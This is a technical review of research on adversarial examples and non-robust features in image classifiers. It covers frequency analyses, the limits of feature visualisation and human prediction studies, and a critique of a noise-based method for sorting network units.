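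### Trucks, frogs and the missing feature

Goh applied the formula to the truck and frog pictures in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are patterns at right angles to one another, ranked by how much the pictures vary along them. Each has length one, so the damage an L2 attack of a given size does to a feature depends only on that variation.

Goh plotted each pattern's usefulness against its robustness. Fine-grained patterns, in which values alternate over short distances, were less useful and less robust. No pattern stood out as clearly useful but fragile, which is the kind of feature the 2019 paper describes. Goh had to build such features by combining patterns, and he found two ways to do so.

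The numbers below are invented to show how each recipe works. A "coordinate" is the strength of one pattern in a picture. Each pattern has length one, and the patterns are at right angles to each other. The attacker can change a picture by at most 0.1 in L2 distance.

The first recipe mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The useful feature is a recognisable coordinate, such as the outline of a truck's cab, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label. The useless one is an independent coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to the label, and it is multiplied by 20 before being added. The variance of the sum is 1 + 20² × 0.01² = 1.04, so its standard deviation is about 1.02 and its usefulness is 0.8 / 1.02, or about 0.78. The length of the weights is √(1² + 20²), or about 20.02, so the attack lowers the usefulness by 0.1 × 20.02 / 1.02,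 or about 1.96, which leaves a robust usefulness of about −1.18.

The second recipe adds up many weak features, such as 400 coordinates with independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.05 with the label. Their sum lies on average 400 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.2 to the correct side of zero. The label contributes 0.04 to the sum's variance and the noise contributes about 0.04, so the standard deviation is about 0.283 and the usefulness is about 0.71. The weight vector has length √400 = 20, so the attack lowers the usefulness by about 7.08.

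| Feature | Usefulness | Cost of the attack | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable coordinate alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Useless coordinate alone | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.78 | 1.96 | −1.18 |
| One weak coordinate alone | 0.05 | 10 | −9.95 |
| Ensemble of 400 weak coordinates | 0.71 | 7.08 | −6.37 |

The ensemble works because independent noise partly cancels while the small correlations add up. If the noise is bell-shaped, the sign of a single coordinate gives the right class about 52 per cent of the time, and the sign of the sum about 84 per cent. If all 400 coordinates shared the same noise, the sum would be no more accurate than a single coordinate.

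### Which part the perturbation moves

The most damaging L2 perturbation changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight. In the mixture, it moves the recognisable coordinate by 0.005, or half a per cent of that coordinate's standard deviation, and the useless coordinate by almost 0.1, or ten standard deviations. The useless coordinate accounts for more than 99 per cent of the change in the feature, although the recognisable one accounts for about 96 per cent of the feature's variance over ordinary pictures.

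A unit in a network could behave in the same way. Sorting photographs by its activation would give nearly the same order as sorting them by the truck outline alone, so it would be right to say that the unit responds to trucks. An attack would also show that the unit is non-robust. Together, these findings don't show that people can recognise what the attacker changed, because the attack barely changes the outline. Anyone who reports recognisable content in fragile units, as Kim and colleagues do, has to address this possibility.

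In the ensemble, the attacker changes the useful content itself. Each coordinate moves by 0.005, half its standard deviation, and together these shifts take the sum's average from 0.2 on the correct side to 1.8 on the wrong side. Nobody would recognise anything in a single coordinate, but the sum could still mean something to people. A photograph, for example, is a sum of simple wave patterns, none of which looks like anything on its own.

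The invented numbers also support Engstrom and colleagues' reply that mixtures can't explain the fixed-target result. With two classes and swapped labels, the recognisable coordinate's average agreement with the new labels starts at −0.8, and the attack raises it only to −0.795. After the attack, the useless coordinate predicts the new labels almost perfectly, but it predicts nothing on ordinary pictures.

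For each coordinate of the ensemble, the attack raises the average agreement from −0.0005 to 0.0045. Because the new value is positive, a new network learns the correct sign and does well on ordinary pictures. The 43.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore needs something like the ensemble. That accuracy doesn't show how many of the attacked network's individual units are mixtures, since mixtures can exist alongside features that are fragile and useful in their own right.

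Goh was surprised that the experiment distinguishes two cases that the definition can't, and he called finding a definition that does so an open problem. The cases are easy to distinguish in the invented example, because dropping the fragile coordinate from the mixture raises its usefulness from 0.78 to 0.80, while dropping the fragile coordinates from the ensemble leaves nothing. But this test requires a list of the parts, which isn't given for a unit deep inside a network.

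*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) avoids the problem by using artificial data whose answer is known in advance. The robust features in this data are strong directions, and the non-robust features are weak, high-frequency directions that outnumber them. This setup is close to Goh's ensemble, and the paper describes it as an approximation.

### Whether non-robust features are mainly fine detail

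Any picture is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad changes of light and colour, and high frequencies carry detail that alternates from one pixel to the next. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so by Goh's formula high-frequency patterns take smaller perturbations to flip. People also easily overlook faint fine detail. These two facts don't establish that all non-robust features are high-frequency, or that this is why they mean nothing to people.

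The online journal Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), a set of comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. In one comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer treat non-robust features as a special case of networks picking up superficial correlations, using image frequencies as their example. They draw on an experiment from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures with only the high frequencies left in reached 50 per cent accuracy, although what remained of the pictures was nearly invisible. With only the lowest frequencies, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30 per cent.

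High-frequency content is therefore useful. But Yin and colleagues had to rescale the filtered pictures to show this content in print, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether people could name the objects after rescaling. The experiment also doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary pictures relies on high-frequency content, because the networks in the experiment had only that content to learn from.

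*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight test pictures classified by a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The network was right when given the whole picture or only its high-frequency part, but wrong when given only the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost like the original. The network evidently uses fine detail for some pictures, though eight selected examples do not show how often.

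They also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of pictures and tested them on unfiltered pictures. Training on low frequencies gave between 62 and 77 per cent accuracy, depending on the cut-off. Training on high frequencies gave between 9 and 20 per cent, where guessing gives 10. This does not contradict Yin and colleagues, because they also filtered their test pictures, and a network trained only on fine detail may misclassify pictures that also contain broad shapes and colours.

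Wang and colleagues assume that people perceive only the low-frequency part of a picture. Their own results from object detection, in which a network must locate and name objects, suggest that this is too simple. Removing high frequencies lowered the network's score from 35.6 to 27.5, and they note that some objects in the blurred pictures may be unclear to people too. Fine detail includes the edges people use to tell small objects apart.

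Wang and colleagues made a trained network less sensitive to high frequencies by smoothing the weights in its first layer. Under a projected gradient descent attack with an L∞ limit of 0.03, accuracy rose from 0.3 to 8.6 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 85.6 to 63.1 per cent. The small gain in robustness suggests that high frequencies are not the main source of fragility.

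Yin and colleagues explain why such defences do poorly. They added noise at one frequency at a time and found that a standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest. An attacker who can't use fine detail can therefore use coarser patterns. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset. It traces the high-frequency view partly to researchers' mistaken assumption that perturbations people can't see must consist of high frequencies.

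The most direct evidence about the 2019 features comes from *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020), which again rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures from a network's activations. Pictures rebuilt from a robust network differed from their random starting pictures mostly in low frequencies. Those rebuilt from a standard network differed mostly in middle frequencies, not the highest ones.

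Later measurements vary with the data and the network. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable at both ends of the spectrum and Tiny ImageNet networks mainly at low frequencies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered adversarial examples and then gradually restored the higher frequencies. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to around 40 per cent and then fell to zero, so the middle and high frequencies caused the drop. For vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches, the drop began at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues saw the same patterns on Tiny ImageNet, which fits poorly with the 2023 result for that dataset.

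Two papers also count against a purely high-frequency account. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that perturbations against a standard ImageNet transformer contain less high-frequency content than those against a standard CIFAR-10 network. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to either low or high frequencies, and both kinds succeeded at high rates.

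*Natural Jammers* studies unperturbed ImageNet pictures instead. On 5,002 of the 50,000 validation pictures, a standard network was correct and a robust network was wrong. After the researchers removed the high frequencies, the standard network got only 23.7 per cent of these right. On another 2,140 pictures, only the robust network was correct, and a milder filter raised the standard network's accuracy from zero to 31.8 per cent. Part of both changes comes from how the groups were chosen, because accuracy that starts at 100 per cent or zero can move in only one direction. Cropping 2 per cent from the edges, without any filter, removed 738 pictures from the group of 2,140.

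The researchers then took the high frequencies from pictures in this smaller group and put them into pictures that both networks classified correctly. The standard network repeated its earlier wrong answer in only 0.17 per cent of cases. If the misleading feature were a weighted sum like Goh's, the transplanted detail would contribute exactly as much to it in both pictures. Either the network's response to fine detail depends on the shapes around it, as *Natural Jammers* concludes, or the detail contributed as much as before but the new picture's own evidence outweighed it. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but if the first is correct, even a complete list of a picture's frequencies would not identify the feature.

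## What feature visualisation shows and what it can hide

If a unit is just a weighted sum of pixels, displaying its weights as a picture shows what it responds to. That doesn't work for a unit deep in a network, because its response to one pixel depends on the values of many others. Researchers instead compute an image that strongly excites the unit and look at that. Kim and colleagues relied on such images when they reported that fragile units carry content people can perceive. But the usual method for making these images includes steps that may suppress the faint, fine patterns a small perturbation can flip.

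### Searching for an image that excites a unit

During training, the pictures stay fixed and the weights change. Activation maximisation, the standard method of feature visualisation, fixes the weights and changes the picture. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the goal as

x* = argmax over x of f(x)

where f(x) is the chosen unit's activation for picture x. The search often begins with random noise. At each step, a program computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the picture and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the activation:

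x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. The program repeats the step a fixed number of times. It climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest, so different starting pictures can give different results.

Unlike projected gradient descent, the attack described earlier, the search raises a unit's activation rather than the network's loss, and it can change the picture by any amount.

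Searching a collection for photographs that excite a unit is easier than computing an image that does. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, preferred computed images because a photograph also contains things that merely accompany whatever the unit responds to. For example, a photograph of a dog's eyes usually includes the rest of its face, whereas a computed image can in principle isolate the eyes.

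A single image can mislead about what a unit responds to. For one unit, the search for an image that excited it produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah and colleagues computed several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was mostly the texture of fur. One of the photographs that excited the unit showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit's images contained cats, foxes and cars.

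### Why the unconstrained image looks like noise

On a standard network, the plain search gives an image full of static and fine repeating patterns. Olah and colleagues report that a long search does show some of what the unit detects, but that the fine patterns dominate. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, but don't claim to fully understand them. They trace part of the problem to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring values. These layers pass the gradient back unevenly, so some pixels change more than their neighbours and a checkerboard pattern builds up.

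The invented truck feature from the previous section suggests another reason an image can look meaningless. The feature gives a useless pattern 20 times the weight of a recognisable outline. Gradient ascent adds each pattern in proportion to its weight, so the useless pattern would dominate the image, even though the feature's value on ordinary pictures depends almost entirely on the outline.

Static in an unconstrained image could therefore come from the checkerboard effect, from a useless pattern that the unit really responds to, or from fragile patterns that help predict the label, like Goh's ensemble of weak coordinates. Nobody can tell these causes apart by looking, so static alone doesn't prove that the unit's useful features are meaningless to people.

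### Ways of making the image legible

Olah and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. One is frequency penalties, which directly reduce fine detail, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every optimisation step. These penalties also weaken real edges.

Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. For most of their published images, Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps, and at each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

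Learned priors use a second model, trained on real pictures, to restrict the search to realistic images. They give the most photographic results, but it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the second model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same difficulty.

A further technique, preconditioning, changes the coordinates of the search. Olah and colleagues describe the image as a sum of waves and rescale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. This leaves the peaks in place but changes the route the search takes. They were unsure whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint, though it seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with the other constraints turned off.

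For the invented truck feature, rescaling multiplies each pattern's growth rate by its variance over real pictures. The outline has a variance of 1, so it grows at a rate of 1 × 1 = 1. The useless pattern has a variance of 0.0001, so it grows at a rate of 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002. The outline now grows 500 times faster than the useless pattern, whereas before rescaling it grew 20 times slower. Both searches have the same unit and goal, but the image would look like static without rescaling and like a truck with it.

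Newer methods also keep the image close to real pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, by Fel, Boissin and colleagues, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and lets the search change only how the waves line up, so fine detail can appear only at a set strength. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say in *VITAL* that current methods often produce unrecognisable images with repeating patterns. Their method steers the search towards the statistics of features in real images.

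*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. It also criticises methods that pass through a written description of the image, because the description loses information, and proposes the EnergyDPS method to avoid that loss.

### What the constraints may remove

Ilyas and colleagues object to such priors because they hide features that help the model predict. If a standard network relies on fragile patterns, a visualisation that suppresses them is pleasant to look at but leaves out part of what the network uses.

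The case for constraints is that researchers usually want to know how a network handles real pictures, and the unconstrained search, as Olah and colleagues put it, finds ways to activate neurons that do not occur in real life. This justifies constraints for the invented truck feature, whose fragile part predicts nothing about ordinary pictures, but not for the ensemble, whose fragile patterns contain all the useful information. The fixed-target experiment indicates that real networks learn something like the ensemble, so a researcher can't assume that what the constraints remove is worthless.

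Some constraints are more likely than others to hide non-robust patterns. A strong blur would remove most of these patterns along with the static. A penalty on only the highest frequencies might leave many of them in place, since pictures rebuilt from a standard CIFAR-10 network differed from their starting pictures mainly in the middle frequencies. Preconditioning slows all the weak coordinates of the ensemble equally, so they would still appear in a long enough search, unless the unit also responded to a more robust pattern that filled the image first.

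Applying random transformations during the search may be the least harmful option. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that ordinary adversarial examples usually kept their target label after small crops, rotations and similar changes, while most of those that exploited one network's quirks lost it. Transformations during the search might likewise remove more quirks than shared features. But the paper tested perturbations aimed at a whole network, and a single unit may behave differently.

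Learned priors can also add content to a visualisation. Suppose a unit responds only to the faint camera grain that marked the cat pictures in the earlier example. If the prior was trained on pictures where that grain appeared mostly with cats, the most realistic image that excites the unit might be a cat with grain on it. People would correctly identify the cat, even though it has no effect on the unit.

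### Legible images from robust networks

Robust networks can produce legible images without blur, random transformations or a learned prior. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used none of these in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, where they maximised single units in the representation layer of ResNet-50 networks. They started from photographs or noise and took 200 gradient steps of size 1. They had trained the robust networks against L2 perturbations of up to 3.0, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

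With the standard network, the search often ended on an image that still resembled the starting picture, or on abstract patterns hard to make out. With the robust network, the search for a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting pictures, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Engstrom and colleagues could also stop the search early to add stripes to a photograph while keeping its original content.

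They also tried random shifts and rotations on VGG16, a standard network of an older design. The images improved but were still, in their judgement, much harder to recognise than those from the robust network. Their evidence is pictures, some from randomly chosen units and some from selected ones, and they did not ask independent raters to name what they saw.

The search on the standard network didn't get stuck. Engstrom and colleagues easily found images that strongly excited its units, and although these images looked meaningless, the units really do respond to such patterns. This counts against one possible explanation for the robust network's more recognisable images, which is that its gradients are smoother. Its activations may change less erratically from pixel to pixel, giving the search an easier path to a recognisable peak that the standard network also has.

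Another of their experiments supports this. They used the method by which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt pictures from activations to try to alter one photograph so that its activations matched another's. Tiny alterations were enough with a standard network, but with a robust network they could not come close until they allowed changes much larger than any used in its training. A smoother route to the same peaks would not explain why the two networks respond differently to the same small changes.

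It is harder to say whether the robust network has better features. If someone deleted the useless part of the invented truck feature, its visualisation would change from static to a truck, but the feature would sort photographs almost exactly as before. Adversarial training may remove useless parts from some units and give others something new to respond to. It probably also removes useful information, since accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 98.01 to 92.39 per cent on Restricted ImageNet and from 76.13 to 57.90 per cent on the full ImageNet. A recognisable image from a robust network reveals little about non-robust features, because adversarial training discourages the network from relying on them.

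### Whether the images help people predict a unit's behaviour

An image may look meaningful without showing how the unit behaves. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with a prediction task. They used channels of Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the convolutional network that Olah and colleagues had visualised. In the main version, participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. The references were either computed images or natural photographs, and some participants' trials had none. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

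Some of the same researchers set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). For each trial, they took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. Fifty online workers took part in each condition. In both studies, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

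| Experiment | With computed images | With photographs | With no reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The computed images clearly contain information about the units, but photographs were at least as useful. In the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Units picked for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

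Photographs had an advantage in that study because participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural pictures. But high scores on natural pictures don't necessarily show that people have understood a fragile feature. If a unit responds to a fine texture that occurs only on dogs, participants can score well by matching dogs to dogs without noticing the texture. The researchers ask whether the features that matter to a network might be imperceptible, and admit that they often could not tell how participants had found the right answer.

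The test with covered squares was meant to separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. In this test, visualisations raised accuracy by only seven percentage points over no reference images. A simple rule, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, was right 63 per cent of the time without using any information about the unit. The test also suits local features better than ones spread across the picture. Covering a square can hide an eye, but it would leave most of a faint texture that covers the whole picture visible.

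In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave more than 1,900 people the two-photograph task, covering 767 units from nine networks. Computed images helped people significantly more with a robust ResNet-50 than with a standard one. With these images, people did better on the robust network than on any other except GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had mostly tuned the visualisation method.

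With photographs as references, scores were around 80 per cent and most differences between networks were not significant. Even for the robust network, photographs helped far more than computed images. Adversarial training seems to have improved the visualisations more than it made the units easier to understand. The comparison is limited because the photographs to be judged came from the extremes of each unit's range, and scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme ones.

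### Networks altered to give false visualisations

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with how the networks processed photographs. They began with two units in the last layer of Inception V1, one that responded to feathers and one that responded to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from visualisations in progress, which it did with 99.49 per cent accuracy. The task is easy because a visualisation starts as noise and never looks like a photograph.

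Geirhos and colleagues added a unit that copied the feather unit when a classifier detected a photograph and the doughnut unit when it did not. The new unit responded to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produced an image of a doughnut. They could do the same to every unit in the layer, and could make the visualisations look like the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent.

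Geirhos and colleagues also used a second method, which needed no classifier. Visualisations usually drive a unit to much higher activations than any photograph does, so they added units that stayed inactive for photographs and switched on only at these extreme levels, where they determined which image the search produced. The visualisations of all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

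They accept that such sabotage may rarely be realistic and offer it as proof that visualisations can be independent of a network's ordinary behaviour. We can also learn from the second method about fragile features in networks that nobody has sabotaged. A visualisation can end up far from any photograph, while an adversarial perturbation stays very close to one, so the pattern that most excites a unit far from photographs may not be the pattern an attacker uses near them.

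Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unaltered Inception V1. They compared the activations in each layer caused by the visualisation of a class with those caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, then rose.

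Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That may be too strong, because an image showing only a cat's face would excite different units in earlier layers than a full photograph would, even if the face was what mattered. They accept that simple patterns may differ, but they expect the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, to respond similarly to visualisations and natural images. Their test also covered only the class units of one network and one visualisation method. They recommend the test for new methods, but a method designed to match real images, such as that of Görgün and colleagues, would have a built-in advantage.

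One theoretical result applies to any method of feature visualisation. Suppose a perfect search finds the pictures that activate a unit most and least, and records both activations. Without further knowledge of the unit, no rule for predicting its response to other pictures is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between those two activations.

Two pixels are enough to see why. Let each pixel range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare two units:

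f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Suppose two features, f and g, each take a two-pixel image as input. Both give their highest value, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1.

Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks in general and for several simpler kinds of function. One of the few exceptions is a function with a known, sufficiently low limit on how fast it can change. For such a function, the two extreme pictures show whether the response to a new picture is nearer the maximum or the minimum. A robust network comes closer to this condition than a standard one, but adversarial training doesn't provide a known limit that holds for every picture.

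Feature visualisation can still be informative without the guarantee that the theorem rules out, as the 82 per cent figure in the first prediction study suggests. Geirhos and colleagues consider visualisations useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and they advise combining them with photographs from the dataset. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can manipulate which photographs appear to explain a unit.

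### Controls for a study of non-robust units

A study of fragile units needs random units from the same layer for comparison. Olah and colleagues found that even random directions in a layer's activation space often seem interpretable, though less often than single units do. If people can name something in 40 per cent of the images from fragile units, that figure means little until the same people have seen images from random units, made with the same settings.

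Researchers should make each visualisation with and without constraints, starting from the same picture, and report the activation each version reaches. If an object appears only with a learned prior, the prior may have supplied it. If a constrained image barely activates the unit, the constraint has probably removed what the unit responds to. Comparing both activations with the unit's activations on ordinary photographs shows whether they are high or low.

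Raters must not know the expected answer, which units are fragile, or which images were made with constraints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, so measuring it requires a group who see no explanation. It also recommends measuring how far raters agree beyond chance. In the task with covered squares, this agreement reached at most 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

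Researchers should compare computed images with photographs that strongly excite the unit, since computed images have so far struggled to explain units better than photographs do. If the unit is fragile, they can then attack these photographs to lower its activation and check whether the attack changed what the raters had named. For a mixture like the invented truck feature, the attack would leave what they named unchanged.

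## Sorting a network's units by the noise they tolerate

Kim and colleagues used tolerance of added noise to decide which units were fragile, then visualised those units. How far their recognisable images contradict the 2019 paper depends mostly on which units this procedure selects.

### The information bottleneck

The procedure adapts an idea called the information bottleneck. A picture contains far more than its label, so a classifier could lose much of it and still answer correctly. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For an internal signal Z, computed from a picture X with label Y, the goal is to

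maximise I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

The first term rewards a signal that predicts the label. The second penalises all the information the signal retains about the picture, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used this idea to find which parts of a picture a trained network needs. They left the network's weights alone and mixed noise into the activations of one layer:

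z = λr + (1 − λ)ε

r is the original activation, ε is noise with the activation's usual mean and variance, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The activation passes through intact at λ = 1 and is replaced entirely by noise at λ = 0. The fit lowers λ wherever this barely harms the classification, so an activation the network doesn't need becomes almost pure noise. Schulz and colleagues then estimate how many bits still get through. Their estimate can be too high but not too low, so the network doesn't need any region that scores zero.

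### Fitting a noise level to each channel

Kim and colleagues start from a network that has already had adversarial training, with an L∞ limit of 0.03 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 255. They work on the last convolutional layer and treat each channel as one unit with its own noise level. For a picture and its label, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Record the layer's activations for the picture.
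2. Calculate each channel's natural variance, v.
3. Add bell-shaped noise to every channel, with variance s for that channel, and let the remaining layers classify the result.
4. Adjust the noise levels to lower the loss given below, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for 200 rounds.
5. Call a channel robust if its fitted variance s is greater than T, the largest natural variance of any channel. Call it non-robust otherwise.

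The loss is

cross-entropy + β · ½ Σ [ v/s + log(s/v) − 1 ]

where the sum runs over the channels. Cross-entropy is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The rest is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and here it compares the fitted noise with noise of the natural size. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they set β to 0.3. Because the procedure takes one picture at a time, the natural variance appears to be the variance across positions within that picture.

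They reason that a unit that still predicts the label under heavy noise must be strongly correlated with the label, and therefore robust. They note that the correlation in the 2019 definition, E[y · f(x)], is a covariance, and they treat the fitted noise as its counterpart inside the network. But a unit's covariance with the label differs from the variance of the noise the unit can tolerate. Fitting the noise also doesn't involve changing any pixels, so sensitivity to small changes in the picture needs a separate test.

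### Accuracy with one group at a time

For that test, Kim and colleagues set one group of channels to zero and let the remaining layers classify the picture from the other group. They chose the groups on the unaltered picture and kept them for its attacked version. The attacks were projected gradient descent and others, including CW, a method by Carlini and Wagner. VGG-16 gave these results:

| Pictures | All units | Robust units only | Non-robust units only |
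|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 40.32% | 99.85% | 13.66% |
| Tiny ImageNet, unaltered | 33.98% | 83.11% | 7.50% |
| Tiny ImageNet, projected gradient descent | 16.13% | 77.59% | 4.69% |

A larger network, WRN-28-10, showed the same pattern, as did SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

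Kim and colleagues also fitted new groups of units on the attacked pictures, considering only successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust units of VGG-16 alone gave the same wrong label as the whole network for 93.43 per cent of the pictures attacked with projected gradient descent. On Tiny ImageNet the figure was 65.84 per cent, still very high for a dataset with 200 classes. They conclude that non-robust features are the primary cause of adversarial examples.

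The robust units' accuracy is suspiciously high. The whole network misclassifies 20.27 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, while the robust units alone misclassify 0.13 per cent. Removing the other units therefore corrected more than 99 per cent of the network's mistakes. If anyone could find the robust units without knowing the answer, deleting the rest would produce a nearly perfect classifier that almost no attack could fool.

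### How the correct label shapes the groups

The fit uses the correct label, which is part of the cross-entropy term. As published, the procedure takes a single picture and its label, so each picture gets its own groups. For attacked pictures, Kim and colleagues replace the picture in the loss and apparently keep the true label. Their examples fit this reading, since the robust units still give "deer" when an attack makes the network classify a deer as a frog.

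An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a network chooses between "frog" and "truck" by adding the contributions of four units, where positive values count towards frog. The contributions are +3, +1, −1 and −2, so the total is +1 and the network correctly outputs "frog". An attack then lowers every contribution by 0.5. Suppose also that the selection keeps only the units that contribute towards the correct label.

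| Units | Total before the attack | Total after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four | +1, frog | −1, truck |
| The two that favour frog | +4, frog | +3, frog |
| The two that favour truck | −3, truck | −4, truck |

The selected units still predict "frog" after the attack, while the leftover units predict the attacker's label. But the attack moved all four units by the same amount, so they are equally sensitive. The selected pair still predicts "frog" only because the selection removed the evidence against it. If the supplied label were "truck", the same rule would keep the other pair, which would predict "truck" just as successfully.

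The real groups cannot be this pure, since the non-robust units still classify about a third of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. But Schulz and colleagues saw a similar effect in the version of their method that fits the noise to one picture and its label. After the fit, the network usually gave the target label a probability close to 1, which they took to mean that the noise had removed only evidence against the label.

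A simple control would be to repeat the fit with a randomly chosen wrong label. If the "robust" units then predicted the wrong label, the answer would be coming from the label used to select them. Another control would be to choose one fixed set of units on the training pictures and test it on new ones. Schulz and colleagues' method also has a version that could work here, in which a second network is trained on the whole training set to predict the noise levels, so a new picture needs no label.

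Choosing groups separately for each picture also changes what "non-robust" means. The 2019 definition averages robustness over the data, so a feature is either robust or non-robust for a whole dataset. Here the same channel can be robust for one picture of a deer and non-robust for the next. A channel that is non-robust for nearly every picture would come much closer to the 2019 definition, so it would help to know how often each channel falls into each group.

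### What a high fitted noise level requires

The loss has a further consequence, which follows from the published formula and needs checking against the code. Suppose the later layers ignore a channel completely. Noise in that channel can't affect the cross-entropy, so only the divergence term acts on its noise level. That term is smallest when the fitted variance equals the natural variance:

| Fitted variance ÷ natural variance | Channel's share of the divergence |
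|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.70 |

The fit therefore moves an ignored channel to its natural variance. Since T is the largest natural variance of any channel, the ignored channel can't exceed T and counts as non-robust, even if no permitted perturbation could change it. In the method of Schulz and colleagues, the same channel would turn into pure noise, which correctly marks it as unnecessary.

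This difference comes from how Kim and colleagues adapted the bottleneck. The standard derivation compares the noisy signal for one picture with a reference distribution that is the same for every picture. Kim and colleagues centre the reference on the picture's own activation, so the divergence measures only how the two noise levels differ and no longer limits how much the signal reveals about the picture. The divergence is zero when the noise has its natural variance, but the channel can still carry information. For example, if its activation were normally distributed across pictures, with the same variance as the noise, the noisy value would carry half a bit.

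The formula also counts a channel as robust only if extra noise in it makes the network more confident of the supplied label, which is an odd condition. The divergence always favors reducing noise that exceeds the natural variance, so the noise can settle above T only if the extra noise lowers the cross-entropy. A channel that merely tolerates noise would stay near its natural variance and count as non-robust.

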